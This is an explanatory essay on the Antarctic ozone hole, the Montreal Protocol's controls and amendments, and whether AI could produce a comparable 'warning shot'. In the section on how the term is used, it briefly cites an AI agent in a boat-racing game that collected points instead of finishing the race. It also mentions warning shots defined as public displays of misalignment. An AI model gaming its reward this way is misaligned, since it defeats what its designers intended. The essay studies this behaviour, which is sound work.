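# The Antarctic ozone hole as a warning shot that tightened CFC controls, and whether AI will give a comparable one

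## CFCs, the ozone layer and the 1987 treaty

The Antarctic ozone hole is a steep loss of ozone that has recurred over Antarctica every southern spring since the late 1970s. British scientists reported it in May 1985. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that chemists suspected of destroying ozone. In 1990 and 1992 they replaced the halving with a full phase-out, which would end production and consumption by a set date, apart from listed exemptions. This order of events makes the hole look like a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger plain to decision-makers while there is still time to act. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) hope for a similar warning before AI does severe damage. How far the ozone case supports that hope depends on many details, including the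 chemistry and the terms of the treaty.

### Ozone, CFCs and chlorine

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins roughly ten kilometres up, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the Sun. With less ozone, more of that radiation would reach the ground. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) expects that this would cause more skin cancer and cataracts, weaken immune systems, and harm crops and ecosystems on land and at sea. Ozone makes up considerably less than one part per million of the atmosphere, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), the US Senate testimony of Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the 1987 treaty.

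CFCs contain only chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Industry adopted them from the 1930s because they were cheap, stable, non-toxic and non-flammable, and over time used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronic parts. Halons, a related family that contains bromine, put out fires in computer rooms and aircraft engines.

The stability that made CFCs so useful also allows them to damage the ozone layer. Most gases released at ground level react with something or wash out in the rain, but CFCs do neither. Only strong ultraviolet light breaks them up, and NOAA notes in *What are the reactive halogen gases that destroy stratospheric ozone?* that this light is much more intense in the stratosphere than below it. CFC molecules therefore drift until they reach the stratosphere, where they break up and release their chlorine.

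Natural processes remove CFCs from the air slowly. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time they take to remove about 63 per cent of it, and NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* gives lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11, 93 for CFC-113 and 102 for CFC-12. If removal takes a constant fraction each year, the share of a release still in the air after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the lifetime. By that formula, about 61 per cent of the CFC-12 that escaped in 1987 will still be in the air in 2037, as will about 38 per cent of the CFC-11. CFC levels therefore fall slowly after a ban. CFC-12 was only 2.8 per cent less abundant in 2020 than in 1993, although part of the delay comes from old refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam that still leak it, as NOAA explains in *Has the Montreal Protocol been successful in reducing ozone-depleting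 substances*.

Once free, a chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a single free oxygen atom, which sunlight steadily produces at those heights. The two oxygen atoms pair off, and the chlorine atom is free again. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen, with chlorine acting as a catalyst. According to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, one chlorine atom at middle and low latitudes can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before a reaction with another gas inactivates it, and many thousands over its whole stay in the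 stratosphere. Bromine is also a catalyst and is about 60 times as effective per atom, which is why halons matter even though the stratosphere holds about 150 times as much chlorine as bromine.

Chlorine does limited damage to ozone because most of it in the stratosphere is usually held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, known as reservoir gases, which do not attack ozone directly. Over Antarctica in winter, reactions on the surfaces of very cold clouds release chlorine from these gases, which made the hole far deeper than anyone had predicted.

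Scientists track the threat to the ozone layer by adding up the chlorine in all the gases in the air. They state this total, the chlorine loading, in parts per billion by volume (ppbv). Each gas counts according to the number of chlorine atoms in its molecule. CFC-11 has three and CFC-12 has two, so one ppbv of CFC-11 adds three ppbv of chlorine. The natural level is about 0.6 ppbv. By Benedick's figures, the loading had reached about two ppbv in the early 1970s and three by 1988, and it was still rising. The treaty's 1991 scientific assessment, which NOAA publishes, projected a peak of about 4.1 ppbv in the late 1990s.

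### From a hypothesis to a treaty without controls, 1974 to 1985

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, at the University of Michigan, were studying exhaust from NASA rockets and worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. This caused little concern because scientists thought the stratosphere held hardly any free chlorine. A year later Molina and Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed a source. *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, published in *Nature* in June 1974, argued that CFCs rise intact into the stratosphere, break up in ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone catalytically. Other scientists and the industry strongly criticized the idea, but in 1995 Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen. Some governments acted before the dispute was settled,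 starting with spray cans, for which other propellants were available. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents continued.

International action was slower and, for a long time, confined to research. In 1977 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which called for research and monitoring, and a decision to draft a convention followed in 1981, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025). The result was the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, signed on 22 March 1985. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, along with joint research, observation and exchange of information. The convention required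 no concrete action on ozone-depleting substances, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. It was a framework to which governments could later add protocols with real obligations. The British report of the Antarctic loss appeared two months after the signing.

### What governments agreed in Montreal

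Negotiations on a protocol began in late 1986. The twelve countries of the European Community led the opposition, and Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted, arguing that alternatives to CFCs did not exist or cost too much. The compromise of 16 September 1987 covered eight chemicals. Annex A of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) lists five CFCs (CFC-11, -12, -113, -114 and -115) and three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402). The limits used 1986 as their baseline.

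| Chemicals | From | Yearly consumption, as share of 1986 | Highest permitted production, as share of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five CFCs | 1 July 1989 | 100% | 110% |
| Three halons | 1 January 1992 | 100% | 110% |
| Five CFCs | 1 July 1993 | 80% | 90% |
| Five CFCs | 1 July 1998 | 50% | 65% |

Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty allowed extra production so that factories could supply developing countries or take over output from plants elsewhere.

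The limits applied to a weighted total for each group of chemicals. Negotiators weighted each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much ozone a given mass of it destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11. In the 1987 list, CFC-11, -12 and -114 were weighted 1.0, CFC-113 0.8 and CFC-115 0.6, while the halons ranged from 3.0 to 10.0. A country multiplied its tonnage of each chemical by the weight and added up the results. For example, a country that used 1,000 tonnes each of CFC-11 and CFC-113 in 1986 would have had a baseline of 1,800 and a limit of 900 after the 50% cut. It could have given up CFC-11 entirely and kept all its CFC-113, which counted as 800. Each country could therefore start with the uses that were easiest to replace.

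The treaty also had weaknesses. Countries with CFC plants already under construction could, within limits, add the planned output to their 1986 baseline. The step to 50 per cent would lapse if two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted against it. Even with full compliance, the cuts were too small to bring chlorine loading down. A gas accumulates whenever emissions exceed natural removal, and given the lifetimes above, the air loses only about 2 per cent of its CFC-11 and 1 per cent of its CFC-12 each year. In the projections in NOAA's *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, which count bromine as well as chlorine, the 1987 terms slow the growth without reversing it. Still, the preamble named the "elimination" of these substances as the ultimate objective, though it set no date.

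Developing countries got a delay after arguing that they deserved access to chemicals useful for their growth, and that industrial countries had emitted nearly all the CFCs then in the air. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person could put off each control by ten years, as long as it stayed under that limit in the meantime. This moved its freeze to 1999 and its 50% cut to 2008.

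The treaty's trade rules made it costly for countries to stay out. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties, and other parties could no longer subtract such exports when calculating their consumption. Bans on importing CFC-containing products from non-parties were to follow. A non-party could escape the import bans only if the parties found that it met the treaty's controls and had supplied data showing this.

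The treaty needed at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It got them in time to enter into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

### Review, adjustment and amendment

Two provisions turned out to matter more than the 50 per cent figure, though they attracted less notice. Article 6 required the parties to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. It also required them to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels had a year to report. According to Benedick, the negotiators deliberately created a process that would narrow the uncertainties and change the controls to match.

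UNEP set up four panels at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, before the treaty took effect, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989). Scientists from 25 countries took part in the scientific panel's report, which was written between January and June 1989, and 43 of them met at Les Diablerets in Switzerland that July to review the draft. All four panels' findings were due by the end of August before a working group in Nairobi, whose task was to prepare possible changes to the treaty.

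The parties could make such changes in two ways, which differ mainly in speed and reach. The first, an adjustment, speeds up the schedule for chemicals the treaty already controls. Governments had to circulate proposals six months before a meeting and try for consensus. If that failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided its members accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, without new ratification. A government could opt out only by leaving the treaty.

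An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding chemicals to those it controls. A minimum number of states must ratify an amendment before it takes effect, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

The London meeting of June 1990 both adjusted and amended the treaty. The adjustment, set out in the treaty compendium of the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, moved the 50% cut in the original CFCs from July 1998 to January 1995 and took effect in 1991. The London Amendment, which added chemicals left out of the 1987 list, did not come into force until 10 August 1992. By the end of July 1993, 65 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

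The table below gives the main dates up to 1992. It dates the first controls for developed countries to 1 July 1989, which follows from the treaty's wording, although UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* gives 1988.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone |
| 1977 | UNEP adopts the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosols |
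| 1981 | Decision to draft an ozone convention |
| 22 March 1985 | Vienna Convention, without controls |
| May 1985 | British Antarctic Survey scientists report the spring ozone loss over Antarctica |
| Late 1986 | Negotiations on a protocol begin |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| Autumn 1987 | Antarctic expedition; preliminary results follow about two weeks after the signing |
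| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reports |
| 22 September 1988 | Vienna Convention enters into force |
| October 1988 | UNEP sets up the four assessment panels |
| 1 January 1989 | Montreal Protocol enters into force |
| 1 July 1989 | CFC freeze begins in developed countries |
| Summer 1989 | Scientists complete the first assessment under Article 6 |
| 27–29 June 1990 | London meeting agrees to phase out CFCs by 2000 in developed countries |
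| 1991 | London adjustments take effect; second scientific assessment |
| 1 January 1992 | Halon freeze begins in developed countries |
| 10 August 1992 | London Amendment enters into force |
| 23–25 November 1992 | Copenhagen meeting brings the CFC phase-out in developed countries forward to 1996 |

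## What a warning shot is and how to test for one

The order of events between 1985 and 1990 makes the ozone hole look like a warning shot, but does not by itself show that the British report led to the tighter controls. Writers also disagree about what counts as a warning shot.

### How usage varies

Soldiers at a checkpoint fire a warning shot to make a car stop, and they aim to miss. The essay *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* uses the term in this literal sense, for an event in which nothing bad happens. Once people die, the event is a shooting or a disaster. By contrast, *Warning shot*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) by raising concern about later catastrophes. It calls other events that raise concern, including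 the publication of a persuasive book, "warning signs".

Definitions of a warning shot differ on whether anyone must be harmed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to build advanced AI, defines it as a limited disaster that works as a "Chernobyl moment". *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as a public display of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The display need not harm anyone. The broadest definition includes actual harm (such as Chernobyl), news of potential harm (the standard example is the ozone hole), and demonstrations of capability (such as the release of ChatGPT in 2022). In 1985 the ozone hole was a set of measurements over a nearly uninhabited continent, so it counts as a warning shot only under a definition that doesn't require victims.

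Part of the dispute is about who needs convincing. In an online discussion, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, one commenter had assumed that a warning shot had to cause at least a death or millions of dollars in losses, since its purpose was to wake up people who ignored ordinary evidence. Another also counted faults that developers catch in training, as long as they could create consensus among experts. The example was a boat-racing game in which an AI agent learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. Specialists could learn from that, but a minister seems unlikely to change policy over it.

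Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had dismissed existential risk from AI. A reply pointed out that COVID-19 probably would not count as a warning shot for pandemics under this definition. Another problem is that every warning shot succeeds by definition, because an event that fails to convince people doesn't count as one. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* similarly criticizes the term as "a conclusion, not a fact".

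Defining a warning shot by what it makes clear to decision-makers avoids part of this problem, because they can understand a danger and still do nothing. But this definition still depends on how people interpret the event. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* avoids the question of cause by using a different term, the "Risk Awareness Moment". This is the point after which a given audience is so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. Any mixture of events, arguments and campaigns could lead to it.

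Political scientists have had much the same argument about "focusing events", the crises that push a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon, who introduced the idea, also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad, and that later work mostly kept only the idea of a sudden, unpredictable event that pushes everything else aside. The ozone hole fits that narrower idea badly, because it deepened over several springs and only the news of it was sudden.

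### What a warning shot is not

A near miss is an accident that almost happened. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was one, and it worked as a warning. Within a year, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. But a near miss can also reassure people. Because no war followed the close calls of the Cold War, some conclude that the danger was never great.

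A disaster is the harm itself. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people and could serve as a warning only about later pandemics. A disaster can also be a warning shot if it points to something worse and leaves time to prevent it.

A slow trend, such as the rise in global temperature, may reveal as much danger as any accident without a moment when people take notice, because they get used to each new level. In experiments, people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake froze each winter than in a temperature curve, which suggests that the way a trend is presented can make part of it seem like an event.

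A false alarm is a warning of an event that would not have happened even without a response. In 1976 US health officials feared that a swine flu found at an army base would become a pandemic, and more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated against it. The pandemic never came. False alarms are hard to tell from successful warnings, because a good response also prevents the predicted event.

An expert forecast, such as Molina and Rowland's 1974 hypothesis, is an argument about what will happen. Even when a forecast is right, sceptics can still wait for an observation. A forecast can also make a later event easier to understand, because the explanation already exists.

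### Two lists of conditions

In 2026 AI researchers who doubt that warning shots will be enough published eight conditions for a successful one:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people now know.
- Timely: it comes before the chance of a preventive response has passed.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: its effects arrive over a short period, so that society experiences a moment.
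- Unexpected: it surprises its audience enough to make them re-examine their beliefs.
- Attributed: people see AI as the cause, and find it hard to deny.
- Productive of backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Met by an available response: a well-formed policy exists, with advocates in a position to promote it.

An event can meet some of the conditions and not others. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and left little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down. The attack was less sophisticated than the Ukrainian one but became far more famous, because the resulting queues for petrol disturbed more people's daily lives. The condition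 about attribution requires only that people believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did.

A second list of conditions, for international agreements in particular, comes from a comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. The conditions are existing institutions with expertise and the standing to bring governments together, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and ready solutions. The list draws on Kingdon's theory that major policy change becomes possible when an undeniable problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, usually briefly.

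Three Mile Island shows why it matters whether a danger crosses borders. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but around 140,000 people left the area, and the accident set back the American nuclear industry for decades. Foreign governments studied the reports and revised their own emergency plans, but they negotiated no treaty, because the failures seemed to be American ones that American regulators could fix. American operators did set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl it became the model for a worldwide association.

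### Four tests

The two lists overlap enough to reduce to four tests.

| Test | Question | Conditions it takes in |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | How easily can people outside the field see that something has gone wrong and grasp what it means? | Visceral, sudden, unexpected |
| Attribution | Can investigators show which cause produced the event, well enough that those with reason to deny it give up? | Attributed; clear attribution |
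| Timeliness | Does the event come early enough for a response to prevent the severe damage? | Timely |
| Available response | Does a workable policy or substitute already exist when the warning comes? | Available response; ready solutions; existing institutions |

The attribution requirement is stricter here than in the AI list. Public suspicion may be enough to start a political campaign, but an industry facing the loss of its product has a strong reason to contest the evidence, and a false attribution can be disproved halfway through a negotiation.

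The reduction leaves out four conditions. One is likelihood, which doesn't matter for an event that has already happened but matters a great deal for AI. Another is cross-border harm, which helps explain why some warnings lead to treaties and others only to national rules. The ozone case met this condition from the start because every country shares the ozone layer.

The other two omissions are more serious. One is backlash, since a warning can persuade people that a technology is dangerous and still make them want more of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this formally with a competitor who compares the value of leading the race, L, with the value of following, F. A disaster would harm everyone by the same amount, D, whoever caused it, so D appears on both sides of L = F and cancels out. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of D therefore does not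 change the race.

It can even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a competitor puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if it wins and 20 per cent if its rival wins. Winning then avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × D, so the incentive to win grows with D. The exception in the model is a shock severe enough to bring in outside liability rules or an agreement to share extreme profits. The result also depends on second place being worth almost nothing. If a follower can still make good profits, a competitor has less to lose by slowing down.

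The tests' other serious omission is political alignment. A warning may pass all four tests even when governments gain from ignoring it. The tests are therefore better at identifying weak warnings than at predicting whether governments will act.

### Chernobyl and COVID-19

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. The disaster was easy to recognize. Fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany, and the Soviet authorities initially evacuated about 116,000 people. The source of the fallout was clear, but the reason the reactor had exploded took longer to settle. It was 1992 before the expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design.

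Governments had a way to respond because the IAEA already existed, had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and included the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months they had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them.

Whether the warning was timely depends on which danger is meant. It came far too late for the people around the plant, and nuclear accidents may not get much worse than this one. It was early enough to help with the next accident, which is what the conventions addressed. They required states to report accidents and set out how to help, but did not restrict how anyone built or ran a reactor, so they were much easier to accept than an end to a profitable product. The accident at Fukushima in 2011 had the same top rating on the international scale and happened under the same agency, yet it led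 only to a non-binding action plan.

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths and was impossible to miss, but people interpreted it in very different ways. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a massive focusing event accompanied by widespread misinformation and political polarization. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the broader worry that societies no longer hear warnings as they once did, partly because their sources of information have deteriorated. To be legible, then, an event must be visible and people must agree to some extent on what it means.

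Attribution was weaker still, because investigators have not settled whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory. A laboratory escape would call for tighter control of research, while a natural origin would call for closer monitoring of contact between people and animals. The dispute also became part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

Some of the response was ready. Researchers developed vaccines quickly, and the World Health Organization already had rules for health emergencies, which its members had revised after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Political interests hindered the rest. Rich countries secured a disproportionate share of the vaccines. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and took more than three years to finish it. The treaty has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States,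 and negotiators left parts of the rules on sharing pathogens unresolved.

Kokotajlo had expected that if COVID-19 killed millions, most people would come to support more spending on preparedness. It did kill millions, but societies have taken few of the measures that would protect them, such as stockpiling protective equipment or improving the air in buildings. COVID-19 came in time to serve as a warning about future pandemics, but the response has been partial.

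### The trouble with choosing successes

People cite the ozone hole as a warning shot because strong controls followed it, so it is a poor guide to how often warnings work. Suppose 40 of 100 hazards produce a striking warning, and governments take strong action on 10 of those 40 and on 15 of the other 60. That is a quarter of each group, so the warnings make no difference. But someone who collected only the 10 cases with both a warning and strong action would have ten convincing stories in which the warning seemed to lead to the action.

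Estimating the effect of warning shots also requires cases where a disaster led to no treaty and cases where a treaty came without a disaster. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa brought calls for better preparedness but no new binding treaty, while governments negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster. The comparison behind the list of treaty conditions is better than a collection of successes because it deliberately includes cases with different outcomes. But it has four cases and five conditions, so many combinations of conditions would fit the results equally well. The conditions may also be graded after the fact, since it is easy to find that political interests were aligned once governments have signed a treaty. The four tests have the same problem unless the evidence for each grade comes from before the outcome.

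A single success can still show how a warning worked if the records are good enough. The useful records show which governments and companies changed position before the event, which changed afterwards and gave it as their reason, and what else, such as the price of substitutes, changed over the same period.

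## How the ozone loss became visible

The British scientists who measured the ozone loss took several years to notice it, and few newspapers paid attention in the first six months after they published their results.

### The readings from Halley

The measurements came from two British stations: Halley Bay, on a floating ice shelf at 76° south, and the Argentine Islands, off the Antarctic Peninsula at 65° south. Observers there had measured ozone since the late 1950s with the Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so scientists can calculate the amount of ozone overhead from the difference and the height of the Sun. They report it in Dobson units (DU), where one unit is the amount of ozone that would form a pure layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. The normal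 October value at Halley, about 300 DU, is equivalent to a layer three millimetres thick.

Even this normal value was puzzling at first. In September and October 1956, the Halley readings were about 150 DU lower than Gordon Dobson, the instrument's designer, had expected from measurements on Spitsbergen in the Arctic. He suspected a mistake by the observer or a fault in the instrument until the same pattern came back a year later. The British Antarctic Survey quotes his account because people have used it to argue that the hole dates from 1956 and that CFCs cannot be the cause. But Dobson had found a natural difference between the poles, since the winter winds that isolate the polar air last longer over Antarctica. An October reading of 300 DU was therefore normal at Halley, and recognizing 200 DU as abnormal required knowing the earlier record.

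For years nobody compared recent ozone values with older ones. In the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the Survey as a young physicist in the late 1970s, recalls that observers wrote their readings on paper. Working out one ozone value with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes, and the stations made up to a dozen measurements a day, so a large backlog had built up. Shanklin supervised the typing of the old sheets into a computer and wrote programs to do the calculations. For an open day in Cambridge, he compared one recent year with values from a decade earlier, expecting to reassure visitors that neither Concorde's exhaust nor spray cans were harming the ozone layer, but the values did not match. His boss thought it might be a single odd year, but after Shanklin cleared the backlog, his plot of the lowest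 spring value for each year showed a clear decline.

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the ozone loss in *Nature* in May 1985, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. October ozone at Halley was fairly steady for about 20 years, then began to fall in the late 1970s. It dropped below 200 DU for the first time in 1983, and by 1984 the October layer was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The British Antarctic Survey puts the rate of decline at about 3 per cent a year from 1976. The Argentine Islands had a similar but much smaller change.

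The three scientists had several reasons to think that a faulty instrument had not caused the low readings. The Survey had installed a newly calibrated spectrophotometer at Halley in January 1982, and the old and new instruments both gave low October values. Ozone had also fallen far less in March than in October, so October values, normally slightly higher than March values, were now much lower. An instrument that simply read too low would have lowered both months. The scientists allowed for errors of up to 30 DU in the recent values, but the fall was about 100 DU. The older part of the record was sound as well, because Farman (1977), in *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations*, had already found inconsistencies between the instruments and recalculated the whole series.

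The size of the loss surprised specialists because their models had predicted very little. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon writes in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, a *Nature* article with the same title as Shanklin's essay, that the best projections of the early 1980s had CFCs destroying 2 to 4 per cent of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century. Farman and colleagues pointed out that scientists often accepted models of a single column of air at 30° north as estimates for the whole globe. Such models could not have predicted the loss over Antarctica.

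### From two stations to a continent

A fall at two stations might still have been local. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by the British research funding agency UKRI, Shanklin said he had at first thought it "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest". Satellite measurements established how far the loss extended. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments since late 1978, including the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS), which could map the whole sunlit Earth every day.

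In August 1986 a NASA team that included Richard Stolarski published satellite measurements of average October ozone from 1979 to 1985. Over that period the lowest value over Antarctica fell by 40 per cent, and ozone in the surrounding belt of high values fell by 20 per cent. The loss began in September, as the Sun rose over the polar region, and peaked in mid-October. According to Solomon, the depleted area typically grew to about 20 million square kilometres, larger than Antarctica.

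The two records complemented each other. The satellite began measuring ozone after the decline had started, so its data included no normal baseline. Halley's record covered the earlier years, but only for the air above the station.

According to the climate science blog RealClimate, NASA's software only flagged ozone values under 180 DU as doubtful, contrary to the popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw them away. NASA scientists noticed a surge of flags in 1984, but South Pole readings that later proved faulty contradicted the low values.

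The South Pole readings for late 1983 were about 300 DU because the observers read the wrong channels on their instrument. Low values from the Japanese station Syowa in 1982 would have helped NASA, but few people noticed them when they appeared in December 1984. By then, NASA scientists trusted their own data enough to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The summary supports RealClimate's argument that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese scientists would soon have found the loss. This makes it hard to accept an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte, repeated by UKRI, that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery.

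### How a graph became a hole

Farman and his colleagues designed their graphs to make the loss obvious to anyone, according to Grevsmühl's *A visual history of the ozone hole* (2017). One graph placed the October averages, which fell steeply, above the February averages, which did not. Another showed the highest and lowest values from 1957 to 1973 as an envelope, with recent readings well below it. They also shortened the time axis, which made the decline look steeper than in Shanklin's draft. Farman thought that even a lay reader would see the point without discussing frequency distributions.

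Later accounts often assume that he was right. An anniversary article in MercoPress (2025) describes "immediate global concern", and Shanklin remembers a considerable shock to the world. But Grevsmühl finds that relatively few news outlets noticed the British work, although he thinks scientists reacted promptly. Farman recalled little response from anyone until the American embassy in London invited him to look at NASA's maps. In an interview with the Catalan history of science society SCHCT (2021), Grevsmühl adds that the Survey's ozone group had nearly lost its funding. The strongest evidence for a delay is that the first press report to show the NASA results ran in the *New York Times* on 7 November 1985, nearly six months after the *Nature* paper.

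That report, on page B21, introduced the public to the word "hole", which Sherwood Rowland had coined some months earlier. It also printed a simplified NASA map with a black patch over Antarctica. Contour lines had turned about 140,000 daily measurements into a shape with an edge. The word was inaccurate, since much of the ozone remained even in the worst places and the edge depended on which contour one chose. But people tend to think holes need filling, as Shanklin adds, and they could see at once that a hole in something protective was bad, which they could not do with a fall from 300 to 200 DU.

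Colour made the shape more striking, though the colours were arbitrary. NASA's first published colour map showed the lowest values in yellow and red, but its films from 1985 to 1987 used blue and violet, according to *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (Grevsmühl and Briday, 2023), which traced the images through newspapers and television archives. The films suited television because viewers could watch the hole open and close. French news programmes showed them alongside photographs of the whole Earth from space, and in October 1986 one programme told viewers that the hole was as large as Europe. Two-thirds of French households already had a colour television. In August 1987 the ozone hole appeared on the cover of the German weekly *Der Spiegel*.

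Coverage varied by country, however. Grevsmühl and Briday cite a comparison showing that leading American newspapers printed far more articles on CFCs and ozone than leading German ones between 1986 and 1990. The gap already existed in the 1970s, when Americans were arguing about spray cans. Wardle, Kerr and McElroy report in a Canadian government review that countries with interested media and vocal environmental movements reacted most strongly to the threat of ozone depletion. The same satellite maps therefore had more effect where people already worried about the ozone layer.

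The link to skin cancer gave people a personal reason to care about a place they would never visit. Shanklin says that "the word cancer made it a public health issue". This is a participant's memory, not a measurement of opinion, but events in Washington fit it. When newspapers learned that Donald Hodel, the US Secretary of the Interior, had proposed hats and sunglasses instead of political action, they mocked the idea as the "Ray-Ban plan", a joke that readers could understand without knowing any chemistry.

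In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that specialised knowledge grows faster than anyone can follow, so people must ignore most of it. He thought the ozone threat still got public attention for two reasons. First, it came with "bridging metaphors", which connect a scientific problem to something familiar. The main one, as Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* retells it, was the shield around a spaceship such as the *Enterprise* in *Star Trek*, which leaves everyone on board exposed when it fails. Second, it became a "hot crisis", meaning that people felt an immediate and concrete risk that mattered in everyday life. Climate change, he argued, had neither advantage. The hot summer of 1988 briefly seemed to provide a crisis for global warming, but the effect did not last.

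Ungar's argument explains why people understood the hole, but his two cases differ in other ways that may matter as much. Replacing CFCs required no change in how people lived, and Shanklin notes that greenhouse warming "sounds pleasant". People also thought of ozone as a shield and feared skin cancer before 1985, when scientists expected a loss of only a few per cent. The difference in 1985 was that scientists had measured a large loss, which people could describe using these familiar ideas.

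People can also draw the wrong lesson from a simple image. Meira Cartea (2016), in *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate*, reports that eight out of ten Spaniards believed the ozone hole to be the key physical cause of climate change. The mistake is understandable, since a hole that lets in more of the Sun's radiation sounds as if it would heat the planet. The confusion did little harm to the CFC treaty, because people who held this belief still had a reason to want the hole closed. A similar mistake about another danger would matter more if it led people to support the wrong remedy.

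### A dramatic loss and a harmful one

The hole seemed sudden partly because the British Antarctic Survey had a backlog of data, so nearly a decade of decline was reported at once. The loss was also large enough to recognise without statistics, and the maps showed where it was and how far it extended.

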